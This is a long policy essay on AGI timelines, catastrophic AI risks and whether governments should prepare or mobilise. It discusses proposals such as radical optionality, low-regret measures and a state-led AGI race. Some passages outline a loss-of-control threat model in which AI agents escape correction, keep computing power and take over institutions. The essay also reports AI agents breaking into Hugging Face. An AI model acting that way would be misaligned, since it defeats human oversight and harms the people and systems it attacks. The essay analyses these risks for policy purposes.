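How near AGI is depends on how much progress is still needed as well as the pace. If it is ten years away at Anthropic's old pace, it is five years away at a steady double pace. If the pace instead keeps doubling each year, so that the company makes two years of progress in the first year, four in the second and eight in the third, AGI is about two and a half years away. No test measures how much progress is still needed, and nobody knows which of these paths AI is on.

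The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects AGI sooner than he once did. On the Limitless Podcast, he had earlier put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 60%. In a November 2026 essay, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics, the field where computers can most easily check answers.

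In a debate that Patel hosted on 27 November, the researcher Ege Erdil put the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. In earlier writing, Erdil argued that AI progress depends heavily on computing power and experiments, so artificial researchers would soon run short of both.

Patel expects within about three years what Erdil thinks will probably take well over a decade. But the first premise requires only that AGI *may* arrive soon, and even the more sceptical of the two gives a one-in-five chance of superhuman AI in about two years.

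Recent errors have also tended to underestimate progress. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Simply predicting faster progress could also be wrong, as Simon's overestimate in 1965 shows. The first premise is well supported as a claim about what may happen, but it would be poorly supported as a claim about what will happen.

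### What could do harm on the scale of a major war

The Second World War killed roughly 70 to 85 million people. AI could cause harm on that scale, or give someone a comparable amount of power, in four main ways.

*Loss of control.* AI agents that pursue a goal people did not intend could treat those people as obstacles. To cause a catastrophe, the agents would have to escape correction, retain enough computing power to keep running and acquire some means of doing physical harm or taking over institutions. The incidents of 2026 showed only parts of the first step. The argument is that more capable systems could complete all three steps, and that a developer may not know in advance which system will be the first able to do so.

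In cases of *misuse*, an AI follows the instructions of someone who wants to hurt people. A new disease is the clearest way for a small group to kill on the scale of a war. The World Health Organization estimated that COVID-19 caused nearly 15 million excess deaths in its first two years. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. Misuse does not require AGI, so it could be urgent even if Erdil's later dates for AGI are right. But attackers would still need materials, laboratory skill and luck.

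*Military advantage.* A country with far better AI might find an enemy's submarines, break its codes or design weapons the enemy could not counter. Rivals would find this advantage hard to measure, and fear of it might lead one to attack first. This is the least tested of the four, because a lead in AI models helps little in war until a country turns it into equipment and trained forces.

*Concentration of power.* Anyone who wants to seize or keep power illegally needs many people to cooperate, and soldiers and officials sometimes refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI able to do those people's jobs would remove this check. Small groups already control the firms that might build such AI. According to Mint, Anthropic's seven founders jointly own a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and four of them can decide how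 to use those votes on any ordinary issue. Control of a company falls far short of control of a country, but the gap would be smaller if the company's AI could do most of a state's work.

Of these dangers, fear of losing control is a reason to develop AI more slowly, while fear of a rival's military advantage is a reason to develop it faster. A government that responds to either by putting the strongest AI under a single authority may increase the fourth danger.

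### What experts' risk estimates can support

Several well-known researchers have put numbers on the risk:

- Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, said in December 2024 that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years.
- Dario Amodei said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".
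- Paul Christiano wrote in 2023 that there was a 22% chance of an AI takeover. He gave 46% to humanity irreversibly damaging its future, by any route, within ten years of building AI that could make human labour obsolete.
- Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton, has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity below 0.01%, less than that of an asteroid doing so.

Larger groups give lower figures than the most worried individuals. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 5%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI specialist gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a span of a few years before 2100. The median for superforecasters, who have good records on short-range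 questions, was 2.1%.

Averaging these numbers would be a mistake because they describe different events over different periods. Unlike a life insurer's figures, they are not based on counts of past cases. A forecaster's good record on short-range questions may not make these estimates much more reliable either. The superforecasters in the tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The superforecasters underestimated AI's abilities, but that does not show that they also misjudged the danger.

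The estimates show that many people who know the technology well think there is at least a few per cent chance of a disaster as bad as a world war or worse. Regulators would not license a power station with that level of risk. LeCun disagrees, but a government would need great confidence in his judgement to plan on his figure alone. The estimates do not cover how much any particular government programme would reduce the risk.

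### The view that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the most developed case against urgency. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic measures.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that inventing a method, building useful products with it and adopting those products happen at different speeds. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and jobs around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because hospitals and power companies will want proof that it is reliable. They also argue that tests exaggerate its usefulness, since a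 bar exam covers only a small part of a lawyer's work.

They apply the same reasoning to loss of control. A system has to perform well in minor roles before anyone trusts it with important ones, so dangerous behaviour should show up while the stakes are low. Organisations can also restrict a system's access, monitor it and keep a way to shut it off, as they already do with other software and machinery.

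Some of the 2026 evidence fits this picture. The amount of code increased 45-fold while progress doubled, as one would expect if AI had not yet taken over the hard parts of the job.

Slow adoption protects society from systems that hospitals and power companies have not yet bought, but much less from systems that their own developers already use. Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, according to Mint. One of the models behind the July break-in at Hugging Face was not on sale. Criminals and armies also do not have to wait for a regulator's approval before they use AI.

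Narayanan and Kapoor narrowed the dispute in late 2025, when they published a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team in the magazine *Asterisk*. Both sides accepted that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built a strong form of AGI, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived and spread in the near future. They also agreed that governments should build the capacity to track what AI companies are doing. They still disagree mostly about the first premise, that AGI is near. Someone who rejects that premise can still favour a good deal of preparedness.

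### The commercial interest of those who warn

Some critics think AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful. Anthropic's timing gives them grounds for suspicion. On the day it disclosed that it had met its threshold, the company set a price range for its shares that valued it at up to $1.02 trillion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Each of the seven founders planned to sell about $250 million of stock. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* argues that the company needs to turn the hype around its product into paying customers.

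Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, objects instead to the rules the companies propose. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Le Pogam complains that laws only firms with large legal teams can satisfy would let the incumbents shut out everyone else.

Anthropic's prospectus only partly fits the idea that the company uses fear as marketing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company played down the danger for investors and mentioned existential risk only briefly. The New Republic, however, was struck by how often the same filing mentioned such risks. Mowshowitz notes that the business plan depends on AI improving AI, so news that AI progress is speeding up may please investors while alarming everyone else.

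A financial interest is a reason to discount what people say on either side of the debate. Jensen Huang, who dismisses the warnings, runs a company that sells AI chips. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, and many of the academics in Grace's survey hold no shares in AI companies. A financial interest matters less when others can check the evidence, but Anthropic's redactions prevent them from checking much of METR's evidence.

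### Small probabilities of enormous harm

The last objection is to the form of the argument. A large enough harm multiplied by even a minute probability is still a large number, so someone who counts all the people who might live in the next million years could use a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction to justify almost any sacrifice today. If any conceivable disaster counts, the same reasoning can be used for or against every decision. Mobilisation, for example, might itself start a war or hand one faction permanent power.

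Supporters of action can reply that their argument doesn't depend on tiny probabilities or distant generations. American agencies value preventing one death at about $13 million when they weigh safety rules. As a rough calculation, suppose that a year of spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project, $122 billion today, cut the chance of a disaster that would kill 80 million people by 0.1 percentage points. It would save 80,000 lives on average, at about $1.5 million each, well below the agencies' figure. A year of a war economy, at $10.9 trillion, would cost about $136 million per life for the same reduction, so it would have to cut the risk by about one percentage point to be worth its cost.

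The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If the American government counted only American deaths, and the disaster struck all countries evenly, both costs per life saved would be about 25 times as high and neither programme would pass. If the disaster were human extinction, it would kill about a hundred times as many people and both would pass easily. The one-in-a-thousand reduction is also invented, and nobody has a reliable figure to replace it. At one in a million, even the smaller programme would cost about $1.5 billion per life saved.

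## Whether to prepare now or mobilise now

A government that accepts the first two premises can wait for clearer evidence, prepare so that it could act quickly later, or mobilise at once. The third premise, that preparation takes longer than the warning will last, and the fourth, that only governments can do what is needed, both count against waiting. They don't show that mobilising now is better than preparing. That depends on how much more harm mobilisation would prevent, and on its drawbacks.

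### Is there time to prepare after a warning?

Governments can give orders quickly, but how soon those orders produce results may depend on earlier preparation. The United States had been rearming since 1940, and officials already knew what they wanted the factories to make when American carmakers stopped building civilian cars about two months after Pearl Harbor. Operation Warp Speed also drew on years of earlier research on coronaviruses and new kinds of vaccine.

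Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that a government needs years to recruit scarce specialists, set up secure testing and design powers that are lawful and flexible. Winter directs the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation where Bullock is a senior fellow. They note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. The best AI systems, by contrast, improve significantly from month to month, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

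A recent case shows how short a warning can be. In an August report for the think tank Institute for Progress, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) estimated that Chinese organisations would be able to deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of the year. On that estimate, the United States had about four months to strengthen its defences. If Franco's essay is right that companies were using Chinese models with similar hacking abilities by early September, the country had about one month.

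People also miss warnings. Winter and Bullock recall that the International Energy Agency predicted for more than a decade that solar power would level off, while the industry kept growing by about 25% a year. Anthropic was also late to notice its own acceleration.

The third premise is therefore well supported for anything that needs trained people, new laws or new equipment. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) makes the same argument about legal and physical safeguards, which could come too late if work on them began only after dangerous capabilities existed. The premise is weaker for simple prohibitions. A government that already had the legal power could order a company to stop training a model within days, though it would need experts to know which model to stop and whether the company had obeyed.

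### Would companies do the work themselves?

Companies already do some of this work. Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes that use AI to find and repair security flaws before attackers can exploit them. Companies also have a reason to prevent disasters, since causing one would ruin their reputation and expose them to lawsuits. But a company cannot pay more in damages than it is worth, so the threat of lawsuits deters a billion-dollar accident better than one on the scale of a war. A company that slows down for safety may also lose customers to faster competitors.

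*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts spending on AI safety research at close to zero per cent of GDP, which is tiny even compared with the AI industry's own research budget, and calls the shortfall "colossal". Low spending alone does not prove a shortfall, since more money helps only if there is something useful to spend it on.

Verification is a clearer example of a useful technology that the market has not supplied. Rivals who agree to limit AI need technical and inspection methods to check that nobody is cheating, but few customers will pay for these tools until such an agreement looks likely. The Institute for Progress reports that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on them, and it considers the technology too far from market for industry to develop alone.

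The policy writer Dean Ball, and separately Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, have proposed that private bodies set safety rules and check compliance under government supervision. Winter and Bullock like the idea but say the government would still need enough expertise to decide which bodies to license. An industry group also cannot force a company that breaks its rules to comply.

The fourth premise holds in a narrower form than the argument for mobilisation suggests. Companies can do much of the technical work, often better than officials could, but they cannot compel a reluctant competitor, spy on foreign projects or negotiate a treaty.

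### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock's answer to these problems is "radical optionality". Governments should avoid heavy regulation for now, while quickly building the ability to regulate well if it becomes necessary. The final version of the argument rests on four assumptions, which LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026) sets out:

1. There is a real possibility that, within ten years, someone will develop "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
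2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what good and harm will come of them, or how best to manage them.
3. A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Building the institutions to provide that oversight will take years, so society cannot wait until the technology exists.

An earlier draft by Winter and Bullock had a fifth assumption, that the benefits of transformative AI would probably outweigh its risks. Without it, people who expect the risks to outweigh the benefits can also accept the argument. The first assumption is also easier to accept than the claim that AGI may be only a few years away. Even someone who, like Erdil, thinks full automation will probably take until 2040 could agree that there is a real possibility of it within ten years.

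Winter and Bullock argue against leaving AI to the market. They say that people who want no new rules usually assume AI will not become very powerful. They accept that overregulation of nuclear power did great harm by keeping dirtier fuels in use, but add that nobody thinks individuals should be free to buy nuclear weapons. If AI turns out to have comparable military uses, governments will step in whatever free-market writers advise, and an unprepared government is likely to do it badly.

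They also reject the precautionary principle, which in its strictest form forbids an activity until its supporters prove it safe. No important new technology could pass that test. They answer the argument that extinction would be an infinite loss, and so outweighs any benefit, by saying that powerful AI might itself prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, and that restrictions in democracies would leave authoritarian states to continue the research. Given the uncertainty, they rely on the record of new technologies, which have usually done more good than harm. That record is weak support, because very few past technologies could have killed most of humanity, and the benefits of the rest would do little to offset an irreversible disaster.

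Their point about prediction is stronger. In 1992 Congress passed a law on home taping that the personal computer soon made largely obsolete. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

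Winter and Bullock add that their proposals deserve support even from people who want a ban, because stricter measures, such as a moratorium on building data centres, had no realistic chance of becoming law soon. That judgement has held up poorly. New York has since paused permits for very large new data centres, and fourteen states have considered moratoriums, according to the Institute for Progress. The institute sees the backlash as a reason to prepare, since frightened politicians may choose crude policies if they have no good options.

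Radical optionality includes these measures:

- *Information:* Make developers publish their safety policies and report more sensitive details privately to a federal agency, then add independent audits.
- *Whistleblowers:* Protect employees who tell the government about serious dangers, even if no one has broken a law.
- *Sharing:* Set up secure channels between government agencies and with close allies.
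- *Flexible rules:* Let a regulator update the definition of a frontier model, and write some rules that take effect only when a stated condition is met.
- *Testing:* Give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, a firm legal basis and more money.
- *Security:* Write standards for protecting models from theft, and make compliance a condition of federal contracts.
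- *Hiring:* Create a reserve of private experts whom the government can call up in an emergency.
- *State laws:* Keep them in force until Congress has decided what should replace them.

Most of this would burden companies very little. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule the US government proposed in 2024, and later abandoned, would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

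The radical part is that governments should be willing to spend "an extraordinary amount of money, effort, and political capital", in the final wording that Clark (2026) quotes in *Import AI 456*. Winter and Bullock would accept a 95% chance of wasting the money on a measure for a 5% chance that it helps. This differs from the reasoning about one-in-a-billion chances, since people routinely insure against events much less likely than 5%. But skilled staff and legislators' time are also scarce, so a government that pursued every plausible measure at once would do some of them poorly.

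### Comparing the three choices

An example with invented numbers shows what the decision depends on. Suppose that AGI would do 100 units of harm if nobody responded, and let *p* be the chance that it arrives in the period a government is planning for. Waiting costs nothing, and a late response averts 20% of the harm. Preparing costs 0.5 units and averts 60%. Mobilising now costs 15 and averts 90%. The expected loss from each choice is its cost plus *p* times the harm that remains:

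- Waiting: 80*p*
- Preparing: 0.5 + 40*p*
- Mobilising now: 15 + 10*p*

| Chance that AGI arrives | Loss from waiting | Loss from preparing | Loss from mobilising now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 15.1 |
| 10% | 8 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 20% | 16 | 8.5 | 17 |
| 50% | 40 | 20.5 | 20 |
| 80% | 64 | 32.5 | 23 |

Preparing beats waiting once *p* is above 1.25%. Mobilising costs 14.5 units more than preparing and averts 30*p* units more harm, so it beats preparing only when *p* is above about 48%. On these numbers, someone who gave AGI a 20% chance, as Erdil does, would prepare, while someone who thought it more likely than not would mobilise.

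The case for preparing rather than waiting is robust because preparing costs so little. Even at four times the cost, it would be worthwhile at any probability above 5%. The choice between preparing and mobilising is much less robust, and it depends mainly on the assumption about how much harm preparation can avert on its own. If preparation averts only 30% of the harm, the probability threshold for mobilising falls from 48% to about 24%.

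If the harm were ten times as large and the costs stayed the same, mobilising would beat preparing once the probability of AGI exceeded about 5%. People who fear extinction can therefore favour mobilisation at a lower probability than people who expect a bad but recoverable disaster. If the harm stayed at its original level but mobilising cost 30 units instead of 15, it would make sense only if AGI were almost certain. That cost should include any harm the mobilisation itself causes, such as a more dangerous race with China.

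The example also treats the choice as final, although a prepared government could still mobilise later. Suppose that, if AGI comes, there is an even chance of a clear warning first. With a warning, the prepared government mobilises, pays the 15 units and averts 80% of the harm. Without one, its preparations avert 40%. The threshold for mobilising at once is then about 39%. It rises to 58% if a warning is certain and falls to 29% if there will be none. False alarms would lower all these figures, because the prepared government would sometimes pay for a mobilisation it did not need.

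Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford's business school, tried the same kind of calculation with realistic values in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He models a society that can consume its income or spend part of it on lowering a one-off risk of extinction. The best ratio of safety spending to consumption is the product of three numbers: how far the risk falls, in per cent, when spending rises by 1%; the size of the risk; and the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Jones's cautious values give 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

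In Jones's fuller simulations, spending at least 1% of GDP a year was worthwhile in most cases, even if future generations counted for nothing, and the optimal share averaged more than 8%. One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, as Stanford GSB (2026) notes, and about two and a half times the Manhattan Project's peak share. That is far more than anyone has proposed for preparedness alone. But Jones had to assume how effective the spending would be, and found that a society should spend nothing in some cases where the risk was low and the spending ineffective. A government without technical staff could not tell which case it was in, and would have trouble choosing how to spend $310 billion. That favours building expertise before committing to a very large budget, though not long before if AGI is only two or three years away.

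### The Institute for Progress's low-regret measures

A low-regret measure costs little, or pays for itself, even if the feared event never comes. Fist and colleagues looked for such measures after AI company employees petitioned for the ability to slow automated AI research. They set five criteria. A measure should:

1. target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
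2. slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
3. cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated research and its dangers prove unlikely;
4. avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
5. avoid creating a regulatory system that people are likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

They found 23 measures in seven areas. The table gives one from each.

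| Area | Example |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Congress requires developers to report serious incidents, including those involving models they use only internally |
| Government expertise | Congress gives CAISI at least $84 million a year and direct access to senior officials |
| Risk management | CAISI drafts guidelines for a sudden acceleration in AI, including thresholds for unacceptable risk |
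| Verification | A prize contest rewards teams for cheating on mock agreements undetected, or for catching the cheats |
| Resilience | Health officials spend $80 million a year looking for new diseases in wastewater and in samples from travellers |
| The US lead over China | The government builds a highly secure data centre to protect models from theft |
| International cooperation | American and Chinese officials use their existing talks to draft shared guidelines |

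The costs of preparing are small compared with those of mobilising. RAND, a research institute, estimates that a full-sized version of the secure data centre would cost $277 million to $345 million. Adding the CAISI and disease-detection budgets brings the first-year total to at most about $510 million, less than 0.5% of what a mobilisation on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost in a year. Other measures would cost more, especially medical stockpiles and power lines.

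Some of the measures are easier to regret than others. Early detection of a new disease would save lives whether or not AI was involved. But seven of the 23 measures, including tighter controls on chip exports and faster construction of data centres, aim to extend the American lead. Fist and colleagues put that lead at about eight months and think it could exceed two years in the best case. A longer lead could give American companies time to be careful, but it could also provoke China, and more data centres could speed up the research that worries the petitioners. Whether readers regret these measures depends on which aims of mobilisation they share.

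### Joining a trigger to a response

Preparation has to include a way to decide when to act. One method is a trigger, a condition agreed in advance that starts a stated response. Under the institute's design for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI advances, the government first specifies which kinds of automated AI research could pose severe risks and sets thresholds for them. If a company crosses a threshold, the government gives it incentives to move staff and computing power away from that research. Those resources could instead go towards spreading the benefits of existing AI, or towards making AI safer and society more resilient.

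Fist and colleagues offer some thresholds, which they stress are only illustrations. One is that an AI system finds an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption. Another is that someone uses an AI system to design and make an effective biological weapon with cheap commercial equipment. A third is that AI models reach a set rate of improvement.

Under this design, crossing a threshold would only start consideration of a shift in resources, and the institute does not recommend that anyone commit to the guidelines yet. In a companion post, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist and colleagues say they are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, but they say their version of it will be impossible to carry out without preparation now.

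A firmer trigger would need rules for what happens after it is met. The AI Futures Project has suggested capping the existential risk each frontier company may create at, for example, 1% a month. This would limit the danger but leave the length of the delay open, because nobody knows how long the necessary safety research will take. If a regulator set a fixed end date instead, the risk after that date could exceed the cap. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows that a regulator can promise both a risk cap and an end date only if it knows the minimum that safety research can be relied on to achieve.

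International pacing has another time limit. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a country that cheats can catch up with the paused leader faster, leaving the other side less time to respond. In one example in *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates that cooperation remains workable for just under 19 months. Verification tools that took two years to get ready would come too late for such an agreement.

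Some steps should not wait for a trigger. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) includes research, infrastructure and training among them, because they take years to produce results regardless of when AGI arrives. It also warns that a gradual response works only if disruption unfolds over years. If AI replaced a large share of office workers within months, a government could not build a retraining system in time.

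### Objections to preparing first

Critics fear that officials will use whatever capacity they have, even on problems they have imagined. Winter and Bullock reply that their measures mostly gather information and expertise, and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies. They also deliberately left out broader emergency powers. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic and supports all their recommendations, is less sure, and notes that a determined government can use a power far more forcefully than its drafters intended. Bullock (2026) concedes that nobody can promise that new powers will never be abused. Winter and Bullock's reply is most convincing for measures such as disease detection, and least convincing for reporting rules, which a hostile administration could use to harass a company it disliked. But a government without this capacity might still intervene in AI, as the data centre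 moratoriums show.

People will also dispute whether a trigger has been met. If Congress had chosen a doubling in the pace of AI progress, both sides could have cited the same METR study, because its figures for Anthropic fell above or below that line depending on the method. Fist and colleagues hope concrete thresholds will help the two camps compromise, since someone who thinks AI will never get that far loses little by agreeing to a rule for what happens if it does. That may make a threshold easier to adopt, but it doesn't settle who decides when a company has crossed it. A trigger based on actual damage would be harder to dispute, but it would come later, perhaps too late. Triggers also depend on someone having guessed the right danger beforehand, which is why *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) says they only partly remove the need for prediction.

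Finally, small steps may replace necessary ones. A government could publish guidelines, hire a few dozen specialists and tell voters that it had dealt with AI. This is the case in the worked example where preparing averts only 30% of the harm and mobilising starts to look better. Winter and Bullock answer that anyone who wants stricter rules can support their measures and keep campaigning for more. That answer gives too little weight to how rarely Congress acts. They warn in the same essay that if Congress overrode state AI laws, it would be unlikely to pass any substantial AI law soon afterwards. A weak transparency law could have the same effect. Congress could reduce that risk by including the stronger measure in the same law, with a trigger that brings it into force without a second vote.

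## Mobilising to build AGI first

People who want the US government to build AGI first, or to help American companies do so, usually fear that China will get there instead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the first full case for a state-led race in his June 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. In *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He said this was mainly a forecast, but he also thought every alternative was worse.

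### The argument for a state-led race

Aschenbrenner starts with military power. He argues that superintelligence would give a country billions of automated scientists, which could fit a century of weapons progress into less than ten years. He compares this advantage to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons. Better sensors might find its submarines, tiny drones might sabotage its missiles, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for each missile that remained.

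The Gulf War is a poor guide to that last case, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. An attacker who missed a single submarine of a nuclear-armed enemy could lose several cities. The political scientist James Fearon expects nuclear powers to find countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. The coalition had also spent decades building its weapons and training people to use them, and a country with a new AI model would still have to do both.

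The next step in the argument is that China could catch up. Aschenbrenner points out that China added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, so it might build larger data centres. China could also steal the weights of an American AGI, which are the numbers the model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so China would not have to train its own.

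Aschenbrenner doubts that any company can keep out a determined foreign intelligence service. He thinks that keeping one out would require researchers to accept strict vetting and constant monitoring, work in secure buildings and rely on American intelligence agencies for help. This is the best-supported part of his case. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) reports in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that RAND also found that companies without government help may be unable to stop a well-resourced state from stealing model weights.

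He also argues that a lead would make AGI safer. A country two years ahead could stop for six months to check that it could control its systems, while one two months ahead would be afraid to stop. But a lead helps only if the leader uses it to stop and its project doesn't push the rival to go faster.

Finally, Aschenbrenner thinks no chief executive should have sole command of what may be the most powerful weapon ever made. "Imagine if we had developed atomic bombs by letting Uber just improvise," he writes. Governments have courts, laws and a tradition of soldiers refusing illegal orders, whereas AI companies' arrangements for governing themselves "collapsed the first time they were tested".

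The project he describes might be a joint venture between cloud providers, AI companies and the government, with a relationship to the Pentagon like Boeing's. It would not have to be nationalised. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The Senate would confirm the main officials, to avoid repeating the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which was kept from Congress as a whole and even from the vice president. Close allies would join, and other countries could use the technology for peaceful purposes if they agreed not to build superintelligence themselves.

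Aschenbrenner wants the government to start early because it was slow to start the atomic project. After Einstein's letter to Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a grant of $6,000. The full effort began only in December 1941, and the physicist Leo Szilard thought the government's slowness had delayed the project by at least a year.

### Which of Aschenbrenner's predictions came true

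The scorecard *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* found that by May 2026 most of his forecasts about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course. For example, he had expected electricity to limit American data centres more than chips would. His political forecasts did much worse. The table updates the main ones to early December 2026.

| Prediction | Expected date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
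| AI beats people with PhDs at raw problem-solving | 2025–26 | True in mathematics at least: in November 2026 Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help |
| A frightening demonstration, such as AI hacking important systems by itself | Before the project starts | True: OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 |
| Fear spreads in Washington, and officials debate an AGI Manhattan Project | 2026–27 | Partly true: Congress was alarmed, but the president said he had no concerns about extinction |
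| The leading companies merge into one national effort | Late 2026–28 | Not so far: Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public |
| Congress spends trillions of dollars on chips and power | Late 2026–28 | Not so far: private companies were paying |
| Democracies form an alliance to build superintelligence | Late 2026–28 | Not so far |

The political deadlines run to 2028, so these forecasts could still come true. Aschenbrenner expected a sudden change, as in March 2020, when governments that had played down COVID-19 imposed lockdowns within weeks. But he also thought a frightening demonstration would help bring the project about, and he predicted the alarm better than what people would want done about it. When such a demonstration came, the president renamed AI and set up a task force, and many of the people who were frightened asked for a slowdown.

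### The Commission's recommendation

In November 2024, all 12 members of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, approved a report on AGI and other issues. The report's first recommendation, set out in the USCC's *2024 Executive Summary* (2024), was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission defined AGI as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to what most people call superintelligence.

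The commission asked Congress for money and legal authority for long contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also asked for a "DX" rating for AI supplies, the highest priority in the defence purchasing system, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. The summary gave no budget. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the commission had left the design to the executive branch.

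Axios also asked about loss of control. Kuiken replied that he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese government, and that people would have to confront the risks along the way. His reply did not address whether anyone could control AGI.

The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, called the evidence for the recommendation "threadbare". The Commission itself found that the United States led in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models. Kuiken answered that the country should assume China might surprise it at any time. Surprises do happen, but always assuming one can justify a crash programme regardless of the evidence.

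Two years later, Rendall and colleagues still thought China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence. Supporters of a race point to a Chinese state investment fund of one trillion yuan, or about $138 billion, that covers frontier AI. Spread over its planned twenty years, that is about $7 billion a year. Five American companies invested more than thirty times as much in one quarter of 2026, though the fund is only part of Chinese spending.

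### The "arsenal" model and an Operation Warp Speed for AI

Some supporters of a race to build AGI want the government to help many companies instead of running one project. In 1940 Roosevelt called on the country to become the "arsenal of democracy", and private firms then made most of the weapons. Benson Pham, who studied political science at San Diego State University, proposes a modern version of this approach in Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*.

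Pham wants Congress to charter a National AGI Consortium in which companies hold most board seats and match the government's money. The consortium would give members shared access to computing and speed up power connections, which can take up to seven years. It would also pay for research that no company has enough reason to fund alone, including tests of whether AI systems do what people intend. It could not build its own AGI products. Congress would have to renew it every five years, and outside auditors would check its spending.

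Pham's closest precedent is SEMATECH, a group of 14 American chip companies that formed in 1987, when Japan was taking over the market. The companies and the Pentagon each paid half of its $200 million annual budget. The American industry regained the lead by the early 1990s, and in 1994 the group's board voted to stop taking federal money. Pham credits SEMATECH with the recovery, though other factors may also have contributed.

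Pham concedes that companies might capture the consortium and use it to enrich themselves. Competitive contracts and audits would reduce that danger, but a board run by the companies that receive the money would increase it. The proposal is for industrial policy, and would probably be inexpensive. Pham models the consortium partly on the War Production Board, but it would have none of the powers that made the Board unusual, such as banning products or deciding who got scarce materials.

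In an Operation Warp Speed for AI, the government would back several competing companies and promise to buy what worked. This approach suited vaccines because companies would otherwise have hesitated to build factories before knowing whether their vaccines worked, but AI companies are already building enormous data centres ahead of demand. Government orders would make more difference for things that few customers will pay for, such as data centres secure against foreign spies or better ways to keep AI systems under control.

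### What the Genesis Mission is and what it has done

President Trump signed the order that created the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the text printed in the Federal Register, calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Its requirements are more modest. The Energy Department must build a computing platform that lets scientists use federal data, supercomputers and AI agents. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific problems for the platform and 270 days to try to show it working on one of them. The order repeatedly makes this work depend on funding from Congress, and it does not compel any company to take part.

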